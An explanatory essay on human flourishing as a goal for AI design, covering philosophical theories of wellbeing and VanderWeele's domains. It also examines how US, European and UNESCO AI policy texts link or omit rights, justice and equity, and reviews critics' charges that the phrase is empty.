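# Human flourishing as a goal for AI design: its critics, its links to rights, justice and empowerment, and how to specify it

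## What human flourishing means

Human flourishing means a life going well as a whole, which includes health, relationships, meaning and character as well as feeling happy. Philosophers have argued about the idea since ancient Greece, and in recent decades psychologists and public health researchers have tried to measure it. It is now a proposed goal for artificial intelligence. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, argue that flourishing should be a primary test of whether AI has succeeded, because capability, adoption and financial return do not show whether anyone's life has improved. Critics of such proposals say that the term is vague and that people who use it often leave out justice, rights and equity. Judging that criticism requires some concepts from moral philosophy, the most basic of which is wellbeing.

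Flourishing is one broad account of wellbeing. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is good for someone in itself, so wealth does not qualify, because it is useful only for getting other things. Wellbeing is also distinct from moral goodness and from what is good for other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a gift to charity, which may be morally good and may help others, but this leaves open whether making it was good for the giver.

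### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers usually sort accounts of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories, a scheme from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the classical utilitarian, measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity. On this measure, if an oyster feels even faint pleasure, a long enough oyster life would be better than eighty years of a rich human life, yet many people would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this result by adding quality as a third measure, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare outranks any amount of animal pleasure. But if a pleasure is better because it is nobler, its value seems to depend on something other than how pleasant it is.

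Robert Nozick raised a deeper objection to hedonism. He imagined a machine that would give you, for the rest of your life, the experience of writing a great novel or bringing about world peace, with no way of telling it from the real thing. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake because people want to do things as well as experience doing them. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure from activities they value for their own sake, which would explain why the machine repels us, and still deny that this reaction reflects any truth about well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats the dispute as unresolved and warns against the habit of dismissing hedonism on the basis of this thought experiment alone.

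According to a desire theory, people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. Someone in the machine wanted to write a novel and has not written one, so the theory explains what went wrong. Economists had a more practical reason to adopt it. They could not observe pleasure directly, but they could observe choices and use them to rank preferences and even put prices on them.

People want things that are bad for them, so defenders of the desire theory have had to revise it repeatedly. An adolescent in a rage may want to kill himself to spite his mother, so the theory should count desires across a whole life. But Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure and creates a fierce craving every morning, which the addict can always satisfy. If the theory adds up satisfied desires, the drug makes a life better. Giving priority to desires about the overall shape of one's life avoids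 this result, but it still implies that an orphan brought up in a monastery should stay a monk, even if he prefers to stay only because he has no conception of life outside. So the desires must also be informed. John Rawls made famous a case that tests even this version, in which a brilliant mathematician knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is then the best life for her. Those who cannot accept it tend to side with Aristotle, who held that we desire things because we think them good, rather than thinking them good because we desire them.

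Desire theories have been particularly influential in AI. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, suspects that maximising the fulfilment of preferences is close to the default view among leading figures in the field, and takes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as the main example. Tasioulas objects that preferences can rest on prejudice or false information, and that they can be adaptive, meaning that people have lowered their wishes to fit poor circumstances.

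Objective list theorists say that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people beyond the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. Perfectionists among them explain the list by appeal to human nature, saying that knowledge is good for us because acquiring it perfects what we are. Others think the items have nothing in common except that each makes a life better. Critics usually object that the theory is elitist, since its proponents seem to tell people that something is good for them even if they neither like nor want it. One reply is a hybrid view, on which the listed goods benefit people only when those people also enjoy or want them. Another is to add autonomy, or living by one's own judgment, to the list.

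These theories can lead to opposite judgments of the same product. Suppose a lonely man has an AI companion that makes him content, and he wants to keep it. A hedonist will probably approve, and so will a desire theorist, at least if the man knows what he is getting. A list theorist who counts friendship as a good will first ask whether the companion has displaced his friends, a worry that Ruan and colleagues find common in research on chatbots.

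### Aristotle's eudaimonia

"Flourishing" entered philosophy largely as a translation of the Greek *eudaimonia*, which older translators render as "happiness". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* explains that Aristotle used the Greek term as a substitute for "living well". The term is used to evaluate a life, not simply to describe a state of mind.

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that nearly everyone agrees the highest good is happiness, but they disagree about what happiness is, as people still do. The same man will say it is health when he is ill and wealth when he is poor. Aristotle first sets two criteria for the highest good. We must choose it for itself and never for the sake of anything else, and it must make a life lacking in nothing. He then concedes that calling happiness the chief good "seems a platitude", and tries to explain what happiness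 consists of.

Aristotle derives the human good from what philosophers call the function argument. For anything with a characteristic activity, such as a flute-player, doing well means performing that activity well. Humans share growth with plants and perception with animals, but only humans guide their activity by reason. Performing this activity well means performing it with the appropriate excellence, or virtue, so the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue. Aristotle adds that this must fill a complete life, since one day does not make a person happy any more than one swallow makes a summer. He also says that a happy life needs external goods, because it is hard to act nobly without friends, money or political power, and because great misfortune can ruin even a good person's happiness.

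Contemporary philosophers class accounts of this type as versions of the objective list theory, and perfectionism descends from them. Aristotle's own account doesn't fit that label perfectly, because he thought a list of goods was easy enough to compile and wanted to know which good the others are for. He also thought that not everyone could flourish, since he believed only free males are born with the potential for full virtue. In *Concepts of Ethics and Their Application to AI*, Stahl (2021) wants to revive this tradition for AI but rejects the ancient acceptance of slavery and misogyny. Stahl holds that there are as many ways of flourishing as there are combinations of human skills.

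### VanderWeele's definition and its six domains

The definition of human flourishing that Ruan and colleagues adopt for AI comes from Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard. In *On the promotion of human flourishing*, VanderWeele (2017) argued that measures of psychological wellbeing miss part of what people mean by flourishing. A person may feel satisfied with life yet be depraved, friendless or entirely dependent on narcotics, and few would say that such a person flourishes. VanderWeele therefore defined flourishing as "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good".

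VanderWeele (2024), in *Flourishing and the scope of medicine and public health*, later amended this definition in two ways. He speaks of the "relative attainment" of such a state, because nobody reaches it completely, and he counts "the contexts in which that person lives" among the aspects of a life. Including contexts separates flourishing from wellbeing, which here concerns a person's life as it bears on that individual, while flourishing also includes the condition of the community and environment around the person.

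A definition that contains the word "good" leaves most of the work to whoever says what is good. VanderWeele does that with a list of domains:

- happiness and life satisfaction
- physical and mental health
- meaning and purpose
- character and virtue
- close social relationships
- financial and material stability

The first five meet two conditions. People generally regard each as an end in itself, and nearly everyone wants it. Money fails the first condition, and Aristotle called wealth "merely useful". VanderWeele includes it as a means of preserving the other five, because flourishing should last, and without stable resources a person's health or relationships may not stay good for long.

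In *The Global Flourishing Study*, a survey of more than 200,000 people in 22 countries, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) take no position on whether material security is a cause of wellbeing or a part of it. They report results with and without the financial questions. When those questions are included, Mexico falls from the second highest average to the fourth highest, and Israel's rank rises.

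This is an objective list in form, though an unusually cautious one. VanderWeele picks goods that people with very different outlooks already want, rather than deriving the domains from human nature as Aristotle would. He allows that people will want to add others; a religious believer, for instance, would almost certainly add communion with God. Choosing widely shared goods makes the list easier to agree on, but it also tends to exclude goods that people disagree about, however important they are.

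### What people owe one another

Everything so far concerns what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. Tasioulas places a second question alongside this one at the centre of ethics, that of what we owe to others, which is where obligations and rights belong. An account of the good life does not answer this second question. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on wellbeing points out, one could hold a highly élitist view of what is good for people and still forbid anyone to interfere with how they live. Deciding how to act also requires a principle about whose good counts and what may be done to one person for the benefit of others. Utilitarians say we should maximise total wellbeing. Egalitarians and defenders of rights hold different principles, but all of them could in theory agree about what a good life is.

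The word "flourishing" can blur this, because its meaning has long included some morality. Aristotle made just action part of the happy life, even though Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics* records the common opinion that justice, alone of the virtues, is "another's good". VanderWeele follows him in treating justice as a trait of character. One of the two character questions in the 2017 paper is meant to assess prudence and justice together, and for the corresponding item in the Global Flourishing Study, people rate how far they "always act to promote good in all circumstances". Their answers concern how they treat others, but not how others treat them.

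The clause about contexts could fill that gap, since a person living under unjust institutions does not live in good surroundings. But VanderWeele and colleagues keep community conditions out of their composite index, partly because cultures agree less about the right kind of community or government than about what is good for an individual. In the 2024 essay, VanderWeele grants that a policy may help some people flourish and hinder others, and says that flourishing should be for all people. When such conflicts arise, he advises building on shared values and giving local communities more power. This is sensible, but it does not settle who should give way.

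Average flourishing can rise while some people become worse off. In an imaginary city of 1,000 residents, an AI assistant replaces the staffed advice office. For 900 residents, flourishing rises from 7.0 to 7.5 on a ten-point scale. The other 100 speak a language the assistant handles badly, and their scores fall from 6.0 to 4.5. The city's average still rises from 6.9 to 7.2.

Breaking the average down by language would reveal that loss. Now suppose the assistant works equally well in every language and everyone gains half a point, but the developer trained it on the confidential case files of those 100 people without asking them. The average rises to 7.4, yet the developer has violated the privacy of 100 people, who may never find out. Better statistics would not reveal this, because the wrong is not a drop in anyone's score.

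The vocabulary for these complaints is as follows. A **right** is a claim that a person holds against someone who has a duty to honour it; the 100 residents had a claim on the developer to keep their files private. Rights, as Tasioulas puts it, erect barriers to what others may do to an individual, and adding up benefits elsewhere does not remove them. If it did, enough bloodthirsty Roman spectators could justify feeding a few Christians to the lions. **Justice** is the wider notion of what people owe one another, including how they share benefits, burdens and power. It covers the privacy of the files, and also the question of who decided to close the office. **Equity** means fair shares or chances, with allowance for people's different starting points and needs. In the first version of the case every resident received the same assistant, and equity was missing all the same. (Lawyers also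 speak of "horizontal equity", which means treating like cases alike and is a narrower idea.)

### Value-laden terms

"Flourishing" and "fair" are value-laden terms, so a person who uses them describes something and evaluates it at once. Philosophers call such concepts thick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "kind", "cruel" and "generous" as examples, and contrasts them with thin terms such as "right" and "bad". Someone who calls a nurse kind approves of her and also conveys much more about how she treats her patients than someone who calls her good would.

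How thick a term "flourishing" is depends on whether it comes with a list of what it includes. A speaker who has VanderWeele's domains in mind means health, friendships, purpose and the rest, and a listener can check for these. Without such a list, "flourishing" means little more than a life that is good in every respect, and Aristotle's remark about platitudes applies. "Fair" has a similar weakness, since one person may mean equal shares and another shares according to need. Both words still convey approval when they describe little, so people who want quite different things can endorse the same sentence. Stahl asks who would ever say that they want to use AI to limit human flourishing, and then how anyone could know whether AI was promoting it.

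## Where AI policy uses the phrase, and what stands beside it

One of the critics' complaints is that AI policy often uses the phrase "human flourishing" without mentioning justice, rights or equity. This is largely true of some prominent US government texts from 2025, with important exceptions, but false of the best-known European and United Nations texts.

### The phrase in US policy

President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14179*, an instruction to federal agencies, on 23 January 2025, in the first week of his second term. Its one-sentence policy section commits the United States to global AI dominance "in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". The order defines only one term, "artificial intelligence", and does not define flourishing.

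The nouns "right" and "equity" appear only in the last clause, a disclaimer that the order creates no "right or benefit" enforceable "at law or in equity". Equity here means a body of law, not fair shares, and other executive orders end with the same disclaimer. Trump comes closest to addressing who benefits when he promises "a brighter future for all Americans".

The policy sentence has practical consequences because Trump told officials to review everything that agencies had done under the previous administration's AI order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. If an agency had told its contractors to test hiring software for racial bias, one official could call the test a burden on American companies, and another could call it a protection for the applicants' flourishing. They couldn't settle the disagreement from the word "flourishing" alone. The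 order's opening paragraph, which calls for AI free from "engineered social agendas", suggests that Trump would side with the first official.

President Joe Biden signed the earlier order, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on 30 October. In it, he wrote of harnessing AI "for justice, security, and opportunity for all". One of its eight guiding principles required AI policy to be consistent with "advancing equity and civil rights", and Biden named hiring, housing and healthcare as areas where AI had deepened discrimination. Other principles covered workers' rights and collective bargaining, privacy and civil liberties, and the risk that AI would threaten human rights abroad. A later section directed the Attorney General to coordinate enforcement of existing civil rights law against AI-related discrimination.

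Biden's order defines 33 terms, including "floating-point operation" and "omics", but not equity, justice or civil rights. Texts about flourishing are therefore not the only ones that leave such terms undefined. But civil rights are protected by statutes that the Attorney General can enforce and courts have interpreted for decades, while flourishing has no comparable body of law.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, in Executive Order 14148. The later Executive Order 14179 may seem to have done so because it mentions revoking "certain existing AI policies". Trump confirmed the earlier revocation in a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, which Congress printed with the text of Executive Order 14148 as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

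That order revoked 78 presidential actions, including Biden's orders on racial equity, pay equity in federal contracting and environmental justice. Trump wrote that programmes for diversity, equity and inclusion had replaced "hard work, merit, and equality" with a "preferential hierarchy", and that the revocations would help to make the nation "united, fair, safe, and prosperous again". So he appeals to fairness, but he takes it to mean equal treatment on merit, and he thinks equity as Biden understood it violates that. An order signed three days later omits equity, probably on purpose, and the omission seems to reflect this dispute about what justice requires.

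The phrase had entered Republican AI policy the previous summer. The Republican Party (2024) promised in its platform to repeal Biden's order and to support instead "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The passage is two sentences long and comes between cryptocurrency and space travel in a chapter on the economy. The only right mentioned beside flourishing is free speech, which would not help a person whom a biased hiring system had rejected. Elsewhere in the platform, the party pledges to defend the Bill of Rights and commits itself to "Equal Treatment for All".

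Trump's acceptance speech did not clarify the phrase, as the Center for AI Policy's *How to Advance 'Human Flourishing' in the GOP's Approach to AI* (2024) pointed out. The Center, an advocacy group, suggested two possible sources, the Vatican and the Chicago school of economics. Pope Francis had called for institutions to protect the rights of people whom AI affects. The Chicago economist James Heckman had described flourishing as including health, relationships, freedom, meaning and a life of "respect and dignity". If either guess were right, the phrase would include some of what the critics find missing. The Center hoped that the party would develop the phrase into detailed proposals.

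The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump's executive order had commissioned, promises "a new golden age of human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security" in its introduction. The officials who signed the introduction, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, gave some idea of what they meant: new drugs and sources of energy, new forms of education, mathematical breakthroughs, digital art, and the reading of ancient scrolls once thought unreadable. This list is more specific than anything in the executive order. It covers health and material prosperity, two of VanderWeele's six domains, fairly well, but hardly touches on friendship and character.

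The phrase does not return in the recommendations that make up the rest of the plan. AGORA's database of AI laws and policies reproduces these as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). They do use the verb "flourish", but apply it to "private-sector-led innovation" in one place and free speech in another. On the government's AI website, a page headed *AI Action Plan* promises a golden age of "innovation, human flourishing, and technological achievement". This list has technological achievement in place of national security, yet the policies are the same, so the list probably expresses a general hope and has no exact terms on which a policy depends.

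The critics' three words, equity, justice and rights, all appear in the plan. It recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that publishes a widely used guide to managing AI risk, delete the guide's references to "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion", misinformation and climate change. It mentions justice in the courtroom sense, warning that fake evidence could deny it to plaintiffs and defendants. The plan gives rights more support, with a heading on free speech and a passage on scientific datasets that calls for respect for individual rights, civil liberties and privacy.

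The plan does address who gains and who loses from AI. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio write that workers and their families must share in the benefits, and the plan includes retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI and studies of its effects on employment and wages. These are distributive concerns, even if the plan does not use the word "equity" for them. The gap is in the treatment of people whom an AI system misjudges or excludes, which was the main subject of Biden's equity provisions.

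### Documents that join the terms

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG, 2019) wrote near the start of its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that AI is not an end in itself but a promising means to increase human flourishing, and thereby individual and societal wellbeing and the common good. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, published for comment in December 2018, had given the corresponding goal as "to increase human well-being".

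The group did not define flourishing either. It based the rest of the guidelines on fundamental rights, from which it derived four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Fairness covers both the just distribution of benefits and burdens and people's ability to contest a decision and obtain redress. The group also held that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, so nobody may trade them off against other goods. Under these guidelines, an official could not justify dropping the bias test in the earlier example merely by pointing to a gain in flourishing elsewhere.

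UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021, uses "flourishing" in the title of one of its four core values, but that value concerns the environment and ecosystems. Human flourishing appears in a principle on proportionality and doing no harm, which reminds governments that AI technologies "do not necessarily, per se, ensure" it. American and European policies, by contrast, use the phrase as a promise. The Recommendation goes on to require risk assessment wherever AI might harm people or their rights.

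The UNESCO text refers to rights, justice and equity throughout. Its first value is human rights and dignity, and its last is peaceful and just societies. Under fairness, UNESCO's members call for social justice and for access that takes account of the needs of different language groups, people with disabilities and others. This would have covered the 100 residents of the previous section's imaginary city whose language the AI assistant handled badly. The members also rule out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, whatever the benefits.

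UNESCO's members came closest to saying how the good life and rights should fit together. They agreed that AI should improve people's quality of life, but that individuals and groups should define "quality of life" for themselves, provided that their definition does not violate anyone's human rights or dignity. They deliberately left the term undefined so that people could disagree about what makes a life good, while rights limit what they may do to one another in pursuit of it. A vague term does much less harm when it comes with firm limits, so vagueness and the omission of rights are better treated as separate faults.

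The UNESCO and European texts give the fullest account of how flourishing relates to rights, but they have little legal force. UNESCO recommends that states apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis", and the European group's guidelines were voluntary too. Trump's order, by contrast, binds federal agencies.

Companies have begun to write such texts too. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its AI model, Claude. Anthropic asks Claude to care about the long-term wellbeing of the people it helps and to respect their right to make their own decisions. When a request might cause harm, Claude should weigh values that include fairness, justice and equality. Anthropic leaves much of that weighing to Claude's judgment, so these values don't have the fixed priority that UNESCO gives to human rights.

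A policy document can omit rights or justice from the sentence that mentions flourishing but include them elsewhere. The table compares the words in that sentence with those in the rest of each document.

| Text | Joined to the phrase | Rights, justice or equity elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Republican Party platform, 2024 | Free speech | Bill of Rights and equal treatment, outside the AI passage |
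| Executive Order 14179, 2025 | Economic competitiveness, national security | Only in the legal disclaimer |
| White House Action Plan, 2025 | Economic competitiveness, national security | Free speech, civil liberties and privacy; equity only as a term to delete |
| EU expert group, 2019 | Wellbeing, the common good, progress and innovation | Fundamental rights as the basis; fairness as a principle |
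| UNESCO, 2021 | Flourishing of the environment and ecosystems | Human rights, social justice and equity throughout |

None of the five texts uses "justice" or "equity" in the same sentence as the phrase. That test is too strict, because it would make the critics right about all five, including the European guidelines. Over whole documents, only Trump's Executive Order 14179 lacks all three ideas. It is also by far the shortest text in the table, so it has less room for principles than a recommendation with dozens of numbered paragraphs. Its length does not entirely excuse the omission, though, since it does mention competitiveness and security.

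### How common justice is in AI principles

Between 2016 and 2023, companies, governments and other organisations published hundreds of sets of AI principles, and several research teams counted the topics they covered. These counts are now mainly of historical interest, but they show whether justice was missing from AI ethics in general.

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) analysed 84 documents and found justice and fairness in 68 of them, about 81%. Only transparency was more common. Ienca and Vayena later extended the work to 116 documents in a review for the Council of Europe, and justice was again among the most widely shared principles. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão, Santos and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 documents and found justice, equity, fairness or non-discrimination in about three quarters of them.

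These figures are based on broad categories. Jobin and colleagues counted a document under justice if it mentioned any of a long list of related ideas, including equality, bias, diversity, accessibility and redress. A company that promised only to avoid biased outputs would qualify, even if it took no position on who should share in its profits or decide how it uses AI. A lenient coder might even count the Action Plan, which calls for AI to be free from "ideological bias". The 81% is good evidence that some notion of fairness was nearly standard, but much weaker evidence that the documents addressed justice in the wide sense of what people owe one another.

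The same researchers treated flourishing as part of beneficence, the principle of doing good, which they found in 41 of the 84 documents. They observed that the documents rarely define beneficence, and mentioned the promotion of human wellbeing and flourishing among the exceptions. So documents that referred to flourishing were at that time, if anything, more specific than those that referred only to "benefit" or "good".

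*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten, Hilligoss and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct evidence on the critics' claim. It compared 36 prominent documents and gave "human values and human flourishing" its own category within a wider theme on promoting human values. All 36 documents addressed fairness and non-discrimination, so every document in the flourishing category also dealt with fairness somewhere. But more than a third of the 36 made no reference to human rights. The flourishing category could include documents that mentioned human values without using the word "flourishing", so it is not a count of the phrase itself.

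Studies have measured how common justice is in AI policy and, more loosely, how common flourishing is, but none seems to have counted how often "human flourishing" appears with or without justice, rights and equity. The word "often" in the critics' claim therefore rests on examples.

The examples do not show that the omission is typical of texts that lead with flourishing. The European expert group led with it and gave rights a central place. So did Sherpa, a European research project that Stahl coordinated. It presented flourishing as one of three purposes of AI, alongside efficiency and social control, from "an ethical and human rights point of view". The clear cases of omission are the executive order and the sentence on flourishing in the Action Plan's introduction. These are hardly independent of each other, because Trump commissioned the plan to carry out the order and the plan repeats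 the order's words. Both also come from an administration that had rejected equity by name in a separate order. With so few cases, nobody can tell whether choosing flourishing as a goal led its officials to leave equity out, or whether they had already decided against equity and wanted a different word for the public good.

A proper count would have to include texts by many governments and companies, some with flourishing as their main goal and some with other goals, and compare documents of similar length. Someone would also have to read each passage and judge whether it gives anyone a claim, a share or a say, because a word search would count irrelevant uses. A search for "equity" would count a legal formula in Executive Order 14179 and a term that the Action Plan proposes to delete, and a search for "flourishing" would count UNESCO's reference to ecosystems.

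## The charge that the phrase is empty, and why justice drops out

People who want opposite things from AI policy can all say they want what is good for human beings. In *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy* (2025), Matt Blaszczyk, a research fellow at the University of Michigan Law School, argues that this makes humanist language easy to exploit, and that some laws put people at the centre in name only. His critique covers talk of freedom, democracy and human creativity as well as flourishing.

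### Language that suits both sides

His clearest example is a dispute over copyright. AI companies want the law to treat their training on books, films and other protected works as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. When the White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI called for a permissive reading of fair use as one of several "freedom-focused" policies that it said would lead to "democratic AI". The Motion Picture Association, which lobbies for the film studios, wanted stricter standards and appealed to American human creativity and the constitutional protection of free speech. A judge could accept all these values and still not know whether OpenAI may copy the films.

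"Human flourishing" has equally varied supporters. Trump made it a goal of his January 2025 order, as part of a policy of deregulation. Andrew Ferguson, as chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, described it as the purpose of both government and antitrust enforcement. By Blaszczyk's count, he used the phrase 17 times in one conversation. Liberal writers on AI ethics had already been asking for policy in much the same terms. Blaszczyk leaves open whether they will get the outcomes they hoped for.

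These examples show that the phrase doesn't settle disputes. They don't quite show that it is empty, because "justice" doesn't settle disputes either, and both parties to a lawsuit usually say it is on their side. A term is empty only if nobody rules anything out by using it, and some people who use "flourishing" rule out a good deal. In *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, VanderWeele and Teubner (2026) apply VanderWeele's six domains to chatbots and conclude that developers should discontinue most or all of those designed as companions. "Flourishing" has content in their paper because they use a list of domains, which Trump's order lacks.

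### People at the centre in name only

A law can have definite content and still do little for the people it mentions. Blaszczyk calls it "nominal legal humanism" when officials formally place the human being at the centre of a legal framework but do not follow through in substance.

American copyright law is his main case. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with the US Copyright Office, naming a generative system he had built, the "Creativity Machine", as its only author. The Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author, as IAI's *Big Tech is wrong* recounts. Despite this apparent victory for human artists, Blaszczyk expects in *Posthuman Copyright* (2025) that the distinction between works made by AI and works made with it will be largely symbolic in practice. He points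 out that a work someone makes with AI can still qualify for copyright if the human contribution is more than trivial.

He also observes that publishers and other intermediaries usually collect the money. Suppose a film studio has an employee rework images from an AI model. Her contribution satisfies the human authorship rule, but the studio owns the copyright in it because she did the work as part of her job, and the law does not give her a share of the income.

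The rule still prevents a company from claiming copyright in material that no human shaped at all. Blaszczyk does not oppose the principle behind it. *A Response to Post Humanist Copyright Paper by Matt Blaszczyk*, an essay on the copyright blog The Illusion of More, quotes him as saying that a truly humanist copyright would direct money to human authors rather than corporate ones.

Human oversight of AI raises a similar problem. The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee certain high-risk systems, and Blaszczyk cites scholars who fear that the overseers will rubber-stamp decisions they cannot evaluate. A benefits officer, for example, might have to approve two hundred automated refusals a day, seeing a score for each claimant but no reasons. Under the Act, overseers should be able to understand and override a system, so her office is probably breaking the law. But a claimant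 whom the system wrongly refused would still need a way to prove the mistake and get a remedy. Blaszczyk thinks a proposed EU directive on AI liability could have strengthened people's rights here, but the European Commission withdrew it.

His other leading example is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which he groups with guidance documents that have little or no legal force. That is too harsh, because the convention is a treaty and binds the states that ratify it. His complaint about its exceptions is more convincing. He also concedes that such efforts have some value, since lobbyists would otherwise not bother to fight them.

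This convention has human rights in its title, and the AI Act refers to fundamental rights throughout. So a government could answer the complaint that it left out rights and still be open to Blaszczyk's criticism. Merely adding "justice" and "rights" to the policy sentence of Trump's order would not help an applicant rejected by a biased hiring system. She would need to know who owed her a remedy and how to make them provide it.

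### Which humans, and whose values

*We're only human after all* (Ryan, 2025) makes a related criticism of "human-centred AI", a phrase Ryan found in more than 1,600 academic texts. Ryan also counted 27 universities with laboratories devoted to it. Its advocates say that developers have concentrated on algorithms and neglected people. Ryan replies that hardly anyone claims to be machine-centred, so the choice is between different human values, and nobody can rank values by how human they are without first defining the human. Drawing on the philosopher Michel Foucault, Ryan warns that such definitions have been used to justify atrocities, as when slave owners and the perpetrators of genocides described their victims as less than human.

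Taylor, O'Dell and Murphy (2023), in *Human-centric AI*, agree that AI has always been human-centred, because people's values guide how they build it. They therefore want developers to state which community's values a system should serve. In their example, developers at a major American health insurer used the cost of people's past care to predict how ill they were. Black Americans had spent less, partly because they had poorer access to care, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than white Americans and less in need of help. Predicting people's health is clearly a human-centred goal, but the developers chose a measure that worked much better for some people than for others.

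In *Which Humans?*, Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025) put the same question to computer scientists. One of their cases is police use of facial recognition, which often performs poorly on darker faces and has led to wrongful arrests.

Other critics think the literature has too narrow a picture of a person. *Making sense of the ‘Human’ in human-centered AI* (2025) studies prominent writing on human-centred AI and identifies five features of that picture, including universalism, individualism and "psychologism". It argues that the picture lacks politics, drawing on Hannah Arendt, for whom human existence is essentially political. On her view, someone designing AI for a city should think of its residents as users with needs and also as citizens who govern the place together. Stellinga, Korenhof and Blok, in *Bio-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2025), object to putting humans at the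 centre at all, because this neglects animals and ecosystems.

Some of this criticism applies less to "flourishing" than to "human-centred". VanderWeele's domains at least specify which goods matter, and his definition includes the natural environment in which a person lives. But a developer who adopts these domains must still decide whose flourishing to count.

However, an idea can be vague and still be about rights. According to *Human centricity in AI governance*, policymakers use "human-centred AI" mainly to refer to human and fundamental rights, but so ambiguously that it is unclear how to put the idea into practice.

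### Whose interests AI policy serves

Ericson, Carli and colleagues argue in *AI Policy for Whom?* (2025) that even policies full of rights can leave out justice. They argue that the EU's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles put growth and innovation ahead of justice, equity and collective welfare, and that this mainly benefits large companies. They attribute this partly to corporate lobbying. Their more original explanation is that lawmakers have in mind a rational, self-sufficient individual who knows what is good for him and can defend his own rights.

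European data protection law, for instance, often relies on consent. A company explains what it will do with someone's data, and the person's agreement makes that use legitimate. Ericson and colleagues object that few people can understand what they are agreeing to, and that individual choices add up to profiles of whole groups. If most people in a district consent to sharing their location data, an insurer may be able to draw conclusions about a neighbour who refused.

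They make a parallel complaint about the AI Act, which they say assesses harm mainly by its effects on particular people and treats vulnerable groups as exceptions. This is partly true, though the Act requires some organisations to identify the groups a system is likely to affect before they use it. But identifying a group does not give it a say, and Ericson and colleagues want workers and communities to be able to contest and halt harmful systems. Their remedy is openly anti-capitalist, but individual consent is a poor way of protecting the neighbour whether or not one accepts that remedy.

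### Four explanations of the omission

One explanation for why some writers on flourishing leave out justice is that the concept concerns a single life, so a writer can describe flourishing thoroughly without asking what people owe one another. If this were the main cause, writers who adopted the concept would tend to overlook distribution whatever their politics or purpose.

VanderWeele's definition gives the idea some support. It includes communities, but VanderWeele and Teubner explain that they count because good communities help the person and form part of a good life. But the European expert group and UNESCO used the same concept and included rights alongside it. Health is also a property of individuals, yet epidemiologists have written extensively about health inequality. This explanation also accounts better for why writers don't discuss how flourishing is distributed than for why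 they don't discuss rights, since a right belongs to one person too. A writer who uses the concept has to add justice to it, but that doesn't explain why a particular writer failed to do so.

The science of flourishing may have narrowed people's attention further. Much of it comes from psychology and public health, where researchers ask individuals about their own lives. This explanation would be convincing if the standard measures left out how others treat a person and authors chose their topics from those measures.

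VanderWeele and Teubner provide good evidence of both. Their measure has twelve questions, two for each domain. They also describe the psychologist Carol Ryff's model, with components such as self-acceptance and autonomy, and Martin Seligman's, which covers positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. Fair treatment is not a named component of any of them, though Corey Keyes's model, which adds social functioning, comes closer. VanderWeele and Teubner say that they used their domains "in part to select the topics" they discuss. Someone who chose topics this way would think of loneliness well before discrimination, if they thought of discrimination at all.

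This holds for researchers but hardly at all for politicians. Nothing suggests that the Republican platform or Trump's order drew on psychological questionnaires.

Politicians may like the phrase for a different reason: it doesn't imply that anyone will lose out. Everyone can favour flourishing, whereas equity usually implies that someone should get a larger share, and listeners will wonder who will get a smaller one. The best evidence for this explanation would be testimony from drafters, or successive drafts in which references to justice disappeared as more parties signed up. The available evidence is mostly Blaszczyk's examples of opponents sharing a vocabulary, which show that the phrase can attract wide support but not that anyone chose it for that purpose.

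The American case does not fit this explanation well. Trump did not need the other party's agreement to issue an executive order, and his administration was publicly attacking equity programmes at the time. UNESCO needed far more governments to agree, yet its members adopted a text that refers to justice and equity throughout, possibly because those words are also vague. The explanation fits academic work better. VanderWeele and Teubner recommend their domains partly as a good starting point for consensus, though even they name some people who lose out from AI, including software engineers whose jobs it makes redundant.

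The last explanation has the most direct evidence, because authors have given it themselves. VanderWeele and Teubner say they will concentrate on the decisions of product developers and individual users, since each person has some control over such decisions. They list justice, job insecurity, the environment and international relations among the matters they will mostly leave aside, but they call these broader considerations "also central", so they did not simply forget about justice.

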